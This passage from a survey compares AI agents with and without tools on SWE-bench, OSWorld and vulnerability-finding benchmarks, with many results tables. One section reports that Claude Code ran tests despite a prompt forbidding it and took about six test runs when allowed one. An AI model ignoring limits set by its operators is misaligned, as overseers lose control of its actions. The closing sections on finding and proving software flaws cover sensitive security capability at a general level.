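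One command shows a file 100 lines at a time, another replaces a range of lines and shows the result, and a search command returns at most 50 matches. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and shows the model the error. Removing the edit command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and removing only the syntax check lowered it to 15.0%. A badly designed command could be worse than none. When the search tool showed matches one by one, the model often looked through all of them until it ran out of budget or context. It solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

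Command design seems to matter less for stronger models. In the 2026 experiment by Yang, Yu and Desell, removing the editing commands from Claude Code and Codex hardly changed how many repairs they completed.

### Repair without an agent loop

The retrieval baseline is weak, and Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a stronger one in *Agentless*. Their system follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the model never decides what to do next. The model first gets the names of all the files and picks the suspicious ones, and a search by similarity of meaning adds candidates. Next, it gets an outline of those files, chooses the relevant functions, and reads only their code. It then writes 40 candidate patches, each quoting the code to replace so that the model doesn't have to get line numbers right.

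With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the Lite tasks at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53. No open-source agent at the time scored higher than Agentless, but several commercial products did, and the best solved 43.0%.

But Agentless does run code. The model writes test scripts meant to reproduce the fault, and the system runs them, along with the project's existing tests, to choose among the 40 patches. The result therefore shows that a model could do well without controlling the process, but not that text alone was enough. The test scripts were unreliable. In 213 of the 300 tasks, the system produced a script that reproduced the fault, but only 94 of these scripts indicated that the human repair worked.

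### Putting the whole repository in the prompt

By 2025 some models could read a million tokens or more, enough to fit most of a project's code. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models nearly all of a project's code and asked directly for a patch. They used SWE-bench Verified to compare this method with Agentless and with OpenHands, an open-source agent that uses the CodeAct format.

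| Model | Whole-repository prompt (%) | Agentless (%) | OpenHands agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6 (files chosen by Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 45.2 | 58.0 |

The two Gemini models did better with one long prompt than as agents, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better as an agent. Some of this difference is probably due to how well each model fits the scaffold. Before the researchers adapted it, Agentless scored only 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro because its software could not parse the model's answers.

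Jiang and colleagues describe their method as free of scaffolding and tools, but this is only partly true of the scores in the table. For each task the model wrote eight patches, and the system ran tests to choose one, as Agentless does. Without this step, which is closer to a real tool-free test, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of a random 100 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's text-only score is still close to the agent's 46.4%.

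The prompts also needed preparation, because only 21% of the tasks had a repository that fit into two million tokens. Removing comments, tests and files in other languages raised this to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked the files by relevance, judging from their names, and software dropped the least relevant. The method cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for the OpenHands agent.

A later study seems to contradict these results. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In an agent loop with only a shell, it solved 31%. It solved none when it had to write the patch in one attempt from a 64,000-token prompt, although the prompt contained every file it needed. Another small model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 7% in one attempt.

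One likely reason for the disagreement is that GPT-5-nano is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference in models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Raju and colleagues cite a similar long-context test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro itself solved only 22%. The patch format is another likely reason. Many of GPT-5-nano's patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist, and the quoting format that Jiang and colleagues borrowed from Agentless needs no line numbers. Jiang and colleagues also told the model to copy out the relevant code and reason step by step before writing the patch. Without the step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 32% to 9%. Prompt length can't explain the disagreement, because the Gemini prompts were many times longer.

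A one-shot score in software repair thus depends on the prompt and answer format almost as much as an agent's score depends on its scaffold. The retrieval baselines of 2023 and 2024 understated what text-only models could do, so gains measured against them are too large.

### Agents that may not run the project's code

Agentless and the long prompts removed the agent loop but also changed much else. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the loop and restricted only code execution. It used the first 100 tasks from each of SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted each task once under each of five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

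In the prohibited condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left out the software the project needs to run. The next two conditions gave the agent budgets of one and three test runs. The fourth allowed any number but told it to consider the cost, and the last set no limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | Tasks | Prohibited | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
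|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Letting the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, run code without restriction raised their success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points compared with forbidding it. For OpenCode, the average difference was zero. When Claude Code could not run the project's code, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time, while Codex saved little.

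The difference of 1.25 points is not statistically significant, but execution may still help. Treating the 400 pairs of attempts by the commercial agents as independent gives a margin of error from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4. Lin and colleagues formally tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points, and confirmed it only for Codex on the Verified tasks.

Claude Code also sometimes broke the rule, trying to run tests about 0.8 times per task in the prohibited condition. Roughly half of those attempts returned a pass or fail result. When the researchers blocked the commands instead of just forbidding them, it solved 63% of the Verified tasks, compared with 67% without restrictions. This 4-point gap is probably a better estimate for that agent than the 3 points in the table, though it could also be due to chance. Claude Code followed the budgets even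 less closely, attempting about six test runs per task when it was allowed one.

Records of the runs may explain why execution added so little. In tasks that the commercial agents solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition, so they did not need to reproduce the fault to find it. In more than half of all tasks, they made a single edit and never revised it. Where they failed in both conditions, their own tests often misled them. At least one of the agent's own tests passed in 81% of the failed tasks in which Claude Code had tested its patch, and in all of those in which Codex had.

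Too much feedback hurt OpenCode, which did best when limited to one run. With unrestricted execution, test output crowded its 65,000-token context, and it produced a patch in only about half the tasks, compared with three quarters under the one-run limit.

This experiment measures much less than the difference between an agent and a text-only model. In the prohibited condition, the agents could not run the project itself, but they could still browse and search the files, edit them over many turns, and use a basic Python interpreter for small calculations. The tasks were also old and public, so the models may have known some of the repairs already. The researchers point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak reassurance because Verified is a selection from tasks published in 2023. Execution may matter more on unfamiliar code, or in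 work such as speeding up a program, where the agent has to measure the result.

### One model in different scaffolds

The choice of scaffold still makes a larger difference than permission to run tests did in that experiment. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists SWE-bench Verified results for the same models in different scaffolds. "Developer's own" means the closed scaffold a company uses when it reports its model's score.

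| Model | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Difference (points) | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 (SWE-agent) | 38.8 (Agentless) | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 (SWE-agent) | 53.6 (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7 (developer's own) | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7 (developer's own) | 7.8 | 22% |
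| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9 (developer's own) | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.2 (developer's own) | 2.0 | 8% |

The better scaffold adds fewer points as models improve, but it removes about the same share of failures for Claude Opus 4.5 as for GPT-4o. Scaffolds may therefore matter nearly as much as before, with fewer failures left to fix.

These published results come from many sources, and the models' settings don't always match. The 20-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably overstated, because the lowest score is labeled June 2024 and most of the others seem to come from the October version. A newer version of SWE-agent reached 49.0%, within 5 points of the best. More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. OpenHands, which offers file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session, scored 77.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, less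 than a point above mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code.

### Reasoning about code before running it

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeskCheck, a scaffold that raised scores by making the model reason more about code it could already run. It is named after the practice of tracing a program by hand. The model traces paths through the code to find the fault, traces its patch on sample inputs, and checks the patch against each requirement in the problem report. Finally, it works out what the program should return in unusual cases, then writes and runs tests for them.

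In one task, a function had to use a list of terms such as "DVD" to identify products that are not books. An agent in mini-SWE-agent wrote a patch that worked only when the capitalization matched, and tested it only on such inputs. The patch passed those tests but failed the hidden ones. With DeskCheck, the same model worked out that "dvd" should count too, wrote a test for it, and corrected the patch when the test failed.

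The researchers tested DeskCheck on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. They used 731 tasks from projects in four programming languages.

| Model | Ordinary scaffold (%) | With DeskCheck (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7 (mini-SWE-agent) | 65.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.1 (mini-SWE-agent) | 59.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8 (Claude Code) | 51.2 | 8.3 |

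The gains are unlikely to be luck. Across the three models, DeskCheck solved 220 cases that the ordinary scaffolds had not, and they solved only 37 of those cases when given two more attempts. The extra cost averaged $0.14 per task.

In an ablation on 100 tasks with MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck solved 53% with all its reasoning steps switched off, the same as mini-SWE-agent. Tracing the code to find the fault raised this to 56%, tracing the patch to 58%, and checking the requirements to 61%. Working out expected results before writing tests raised it to 68%, the largest increase. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that agents' own tests often pass on wrong patches. Running code may have added so little in their experiment partly because the agents chose poor tests.

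Tracing also helped where tests were hard to set up. In another task, mini-SWE-agent spent 14 steps trying to build a test involving several processes, gave up, and submitted a patch with one wrong condition. DeskCheck started with the same patch and found the mistake by tracing the patch. Such traces can be wrong, as Tong and colleagues' experiment with simulated programs suggests. The repair step dismissed about a third of the warnings from the requirements check as false alarms.

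### Current scores and the standing of the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem report never mentioned. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

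By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). It failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. Skill alone is unlikely to explain those passes, and the model could plausibly have memorized the published repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models at its launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved about 23% of the tasks in SWE-agent. In November 2026, Morph (2026) listed Muse Spark 1.1 as the best model in Scale AI's common scaffold, at 61.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 as the best among developer-reported scores, at 89.9%. The models differ, so the 28-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffolds. None of these scores comes with a text-only score for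 comparison.

SWE-bench Pro also rejects some correct repairs. Liu and colleagues had three people review the 234 tasks that MiniMax-M3 failed with both DeskCheck and mini-SWE-agent. The reviewers judged about 40% of the patches from each scaffold to be correct. These rejections lower both scores by a similar amount, so they probably don't explain the difference between the scaffolds.

Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. DeepSWE uses tasks written for the benchmark instead of past repairs, and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as SWE-bench Pro's. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Senior SWE-Bench also tests whether a solution is well designed. Ehrenberg reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of its tasks when only basic correctness counted, but 15.9% when design counted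 too. Claude Fable 5 led on the stricter measure in July 2026, with 29.1%.

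## What has control of a screen, mouse and keyboard added?

A programming agent can work with files and a shell, but much office work happens in programs designed for a mouse, so it requires computer control. A text-only model can't operate a desktop, so the most informative comparisons are between different ways of controlling the same machine.

### How a model operates a desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of computer control. It has 369 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the model must fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value from the cell above.

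The agent loop works as it does with a shell, except that the model receives a screenshot at each step instead of printed output. It then outputs a command such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks at that point on the screen, or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`, which copies the selection. The loop ends when the model marks the task as done or impossible, or reaches a step limit.

A script then checks the final state of the machine. It might compare the cells of the saved spreadsheet with the correct values, or confirm that the browser no longer holds any cookies from Amazon. An agent that fills the blank cells with a Python script therefore gets the same credit as one that clicks on each cell.

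### From 12% to 86%

In April 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. Models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same action, or failed to handle unexpected windows. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% from screenshots alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, which corrected many faulty tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. The early models were also limited to 15 steps, while Fable 5 could take 100. The table gives scores on OSWorld-Verified, in percent, for models that had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard but no separate tool for running code.

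| Model | Tested | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Jul 2025 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jul 2025 | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jul 2025 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mar 2026 | not listed | not listed | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | not listed | not listed | 83.4 |
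| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | not listed | not listed | 86.0 |

Raising the step limit added 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, so higher limits probably account for part of the rise since 2024. But scores also rose by about 50 points between tests about a year apart that both had a limit of 100 steps.

This rise came from models getting better at using the same screen, mouse and keyboard. A text-only model can't change anything on the machine, so it would score zero however capable it was, unless it called every task impossible and got credit for the roughly 8% that are impossible by design. Computer control therefore accounts for nearly the whole score of every model in the table.

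Newer models also need less scaffolding. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5 played through the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Earlier models had needed a complex scaffold with extra tools and game data such as maps. This is one demonstration without a success rate, but it is consistent with the scores.

Fable 5's 86% is weak evidence that it operates a computer better than people do. The people in the comparison were college students working on the uncorrected tasks, and some probably had to learn the software as they went. Epoch AI reviewed a corrected version and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some instructions were also so ambiguous that interpreting them was the hardest part of the task. The maintainers have continued to revise the tasks, so small differences between OSWorld-Verified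 scores are hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how much of the score depends on using the screen. Epoch AI's reviewers judged that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets, although its scaffold had no code tool. A model tested as "screen only" may therefore still write and run programs through the screen.

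### Tasks that take people hours

The original OSWorld tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and recovers employee details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

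Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent can earn partial credit. The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. A large gap between the full-completion rate and the partial score is expected, because full completion requires passing every checkpoint. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete about a quarter of its tasks.

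The agents' main problems on this benchmark were losing track of stated conditions, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their work, rather than clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. No model completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

Letting Claude Opus 4.8 send several actions at once instead of one at a time raised its completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6% and its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. The models had no separate code channel, but they still used code heavily. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface.

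Partial scores rose quickly after the launch. By early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. These later figures call for some caution because the maintainers released new task files in August and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on only a subset of the tasks.

Reported results for the same model can differ substantially. Before the August release, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% full completion and 77.67% partial credit. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its official scores on the August files as 31.43% and 68.31%. The new files may have made the test harder, but nobody has established the cause. The 44.33% completion rate matches 43 out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108, so that result may leave some tasks out.

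### Screen control against code

To measure what the screen itself contributes, researchers have to keep the tasks fixed and change how the agent operates the computer. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this on OSWorld, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on its own set of 440 matched tasks in 18 programs, and *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) on OSWorld 2.0. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the last row, which gives partial scores.

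| Study | Model | Code or commands only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | o3 with two helper models | 35.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 24.3 | 59.1 | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.3 | 55.9 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9 | 54.8 | 61.6 |

Screen control beat code or commands in every row, and combining them did best where researchers tested it. But each study restricted or changed something besides the interface, and the size of the gaps depends on those choices.

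In CoAct-1, OpenAI's o3 planned the work and divided it between o4-mini, which wrote and ran scripts, and a model that OpenAI had trained to operate a screen. Adding screen control to scripts raised the score by 25 points, while adding scripts to screen control raised it by 10. Scripts helped most in office programs, where the score rose from 43.5% with screen control alone to 64.8% with both. In the browser, email program and video player, scripts alone completed 16.2% of tasks, compared with 58.8% for screen control alone.

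Different models wrote the scripts and made the clicks, so the gap between scripts and clicks partly reflects which model was stronger. Adding o3 as a planner raised the screen model's score from about 31% to 50.7%, a larger gain than the scripts then added.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same models both ways. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through commands. But the agents had to use a prepared set of commands for each program and were not allowed to edit the files directly with their own scripts, so the result does not show how screen control compares with code in general.

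Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. When the researchers repaired the gaps, the best command agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the scoring checks to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is an upper estimate of what better commands would achieve. The gain is still strong evidence that missing commands, rather than a lack of ability in the model, caused much of the deficit. A review of 80 of that agent's failures supports this, tracing 93.8% of them to gaps or faults in the commands.

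The restriction to fixed commands matters a lot for spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 completed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks through the screen and none through the fixed commands. In CoAct-1, where the agent could write any script, code helped most with office work.

StateAct lets Claude Opus 4.8 write and run code freely and passes work that needs the screen to a separate helper. This raised the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% with screen control to 26.9%, a gain of about seven tasks. It also cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. With only a shell, the partial score was 45.9%, below the 54.8% for screen control.

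The full system scored 15.7 points higher than the shell version, but the screen probably added less than that. The agent called its screen helper on only 28 of the 108 tasks, so those tasks would have had to gain about 61 points each on average to account for the whole difference. The full system also has a browser helper, a separate check of the finished work and better memory management, some of which the shell version may lack. The way the parts are combined also matters, since the agent's partial score fell from 61.6% to 51.3% when the main agent controlled the screen itself instead of using the helper.

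### A third way to reach a program

Many desktop programs also provide accessibility data, which describes their buttons, menus and text fields in a structured form for screen readers. This data lets an agent select a button by name instead of locating it in a screenshot. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 code execution, accessibility data and screen control, then tested it without accessibility data and, separately, without screen control. They ran each version three times on 361 OSWorld tasks.

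The agent scored 65.6% with everything available, 62.8% without accessibility data, and 66.1% without screenshots and mouse control. The half-point difference between the first and last scores is well within the variation between runs, but the agent needed about 12% more steps without screenshots and mouse control.

The agent without a screen could still press the same buttons through the accessibility data. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.4 usually didn't need pictures of the programs, but it doesn't show that code alone was enough. All the versions could run code, so the study can't measure what code added.

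Screenshots can fill gaps in accessibility data. In one recorded run, the agent typed "Square" into a field in GIMP, but the accessibility data did not include the new value. A screenshot confirmed that the text was there, and the agent returned to the accessibility data to press OK. Among other models, GPT-5.4 used accessibility data for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%.

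The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard records which systems had coding actions or accessibility data, but its scores don't isolate the effect of either. The top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2% with coding actions, only about 4 points more than Fable 5 scored without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, which added coding actions but also changed the scaffold.

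The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 in several scaffolds, each limited to 100 steps. One without coding actions scored 67.1%, while three with them scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% in single attempts. Coding actions may well help, but the choice of scaffold matters at least as much here. The only model listed with accessibility data is a version of AutoGLM-OS, which scored 47.3%, and one entry is too few to draw any conclusion about that data.

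The choice of tasks can also determine which interface scores higher. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks selected to favor commands, and all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents. The best command-line agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, completed 68.9% of the tasks. The screen agents used much smaller models, so the result would be hard to interpret even with a neutral set of tasks. The command-line agents' advantage was largest in tasks that required filtering or ranking many items, where E-Bench also found that writing code helps.

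A terminal can also work better than screen control on business platforms with good programming interfaces. *CUAWright* (2026) cites a study by Bechard and colleagues in which an agent that wrote code to call those interfaces outperformed agents that used the screen or prepared tools.

By contrast, *OpenComputer* (2026) concludes that visual interaction still helped on desktop tasks chosen because a terminal could handle them. The terminal was faster, with Claude Code averaging 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both worked through the screen.

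### Paid freelance projects

A script can check the values in a spreadsheet, but not whether a client would accept a design or a video. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests agents on freelance projects that someone paid a professional to do. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached it on 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

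The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is direct evidence that agents can now do a substantial share of some paid computer work to a professional standard. As with OSWorld, the rise does not measure the gain from adding tools. Fable 5.2 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 5.5, a model from the same company, which suggests that such work requires more than access to a computer.

The index scores finished products, so it doesn't measure how much of a freelancer's job an agent could take over. That job also includes finding clients and working out what they want. Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost six projects in ten, so a client would have to check every result and have the failures redone. Whether using the agent saves money depends on the cost of that checking, which the success rate doesn't include.

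## How far do tools raise a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities?

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, for example to crash the program or take control of it. A computer can often confirm a vulnerability by itself. An agent that suspects one can run the program on a suitable input and see whether it crashes, while a text-only model has to predict the result. Code execution should therefore help a great deal in vulnerability research, and in some experiments it does, though in others removing a tool changes nothing.

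### Project Naptime and its headline figures

Glazunov and Brand (2024) reported an early result from Project Naptime, which they built at Project Zero, Google's security research team. They gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter, and a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows its internal state. They tested the models on two sets of small artificial programs from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. One set contained buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and the other contained more complicated memory errors. They reported that scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the first set and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the second.

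Both comparisons exaggerate the gain from tools. The low scores, from Meta's paper, are for a single attempt, while the high scores are the best of up to twenty attempts. The 0.24 is also a different model's score; GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's test with equal numbers of attempts, which allows a fairer comparison for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test set | Attempts | Without tools | With Naptime | Difference |
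|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Memory corruption | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Memory corruption | 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The gain on buffer overflows is large however many attempts the model had. Without tools, the model earned some partial credit but never fully solved a problem. On memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from its original 0.16 to 0.76. Adding software that makes memory errors crash a program more reliably accounts for 0.16 of that rise, nineteen extra attempts for 0.10, and Naptime for the remaining 0.34. The last two rows of the table are from a repeat of the test after Glazunov and Brand removed an easy, unintended way to cause a crash.

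Even these differences don't measure the tools alone. Meta's prompt required an answer with no reasoning, while Naptime let the model reason over as many as sixteen steps. A text-only model that could reason first might have done much better than the one in the table.

The gain also depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With twenty attempts at the buffer overflows, tools raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.02 to 0.99, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.19 to 0.21. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the tools, and 0.72 when the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability.

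### The same targets with and without feedback

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed much less between their two conditions. They began with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. When an input took the program down a new path, they recorded the branch where the program chose that path and kept the input secret. An agent then received the source code and had to write an input that would reach the same branch. The test has 60 such targets in 16 real programs. Every target is reachable, and there is no published answer for a model to remember.

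In one condition, the agent could submit draft inputs to a checker. The checker returned a rough score for how far the program had gone along the right path, and reported whether it had reached the right function or taken the branch. In the other condition, the agent had to work this out from the code. The table gives the percentage of targets reached by seven models in the Claude Code scaffold, with one attempt per target.

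| Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 15.0 | 20% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 22% |
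| Mean | 19.3 | 36.4 | 17.1 | 21% |

All seven models gained, and total successes rose from 81 to 153 in 420 attempts, far more than chance would explain. The results for individual models are less certain. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, reached only three more targets with feedback than without it, which could easily be luck.

The models that did best without feedback tended to gain least from it. Unlike the strong models on the AIME, Qwen3.8-Max had plenty of room to improve, since it still missed half of these targets. It may be better at inferring the checker's feedback from the code. Luck probably exaggerates the pattern, though, because a lucky run without feedback both raises a model's starting score and shrinks its gain.

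In a separate test of GLM-5.1, more reasoning did not make up for the lack of feedback. Feedback raised the success rate from 6.7% to 25.0% at low reasoning effort, from 3.3% to 28.3% at medium, and from 18.3% to 38.3% at high, so the model did better at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. On AIME 2025, by contrast, extra reasoning had made up for the lack of an interpreter.

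Feedback raised the share of attempts that reached the target function from 62.6% to 75.2%. Among those attempts, it raised the share that went on to take the right branch from 30.8% to 48.4%. Without feedback, an agent sometimes stopped at a near miss because it could not detect that it had missed.

Feedback helped much less in a different scaffold. Shi and colleagues also ran five of the models in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, where feedback raised the average success rate by 4 points, from 3.2% to 7.2%. The same five models had gained 21 points in Claude Code. More checking didn't necessarily help. In Terminus 2, Kimi-K2.6 typically consulted the checker about 25 times per target and succeeded on 3.7% of the targets. In its developer's own scaffold, it typically consulted the checker 4 times per target and succeeded on 16.7%.

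SWE-Test measures the value of one kind of feedback, not the full difference between an agent and a text-only model. Agents in both conditions worked in a container with network access and had up to 24 hours per target. Reaching a chosen branch is only part of finding a vulnerability. In a more realistic test, five models spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, with a tool that reported which code they had not yet reached. Together they found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers confirmed by hand, but the researchers did not run the test without the tool for comparison.

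### Finding a flaw and proving it

Much commercial software comes as machine code, without its source code. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on such software in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* ("COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf). They used 20 Windows components with a total of 64 vulnerable functions, and scored finding a flaw separately from proving it. To prove a flaw, an agent had to write a program that made the component crash under a debugger. The researchers grouped the flaws into 40 cases for the proof stage.

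All the agents could read a reconstruction of the source code. Some could also run their test programs and see what happened. The full set of tools added better ways to navigate the code, a debugger, and information about how to start each component.

| Agent | Found, basic tools | Found, all tools | Proved, basic tools | Proved, with execution | Proved, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 61 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 0 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
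| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 of 64 | 62 of 64 | 0 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

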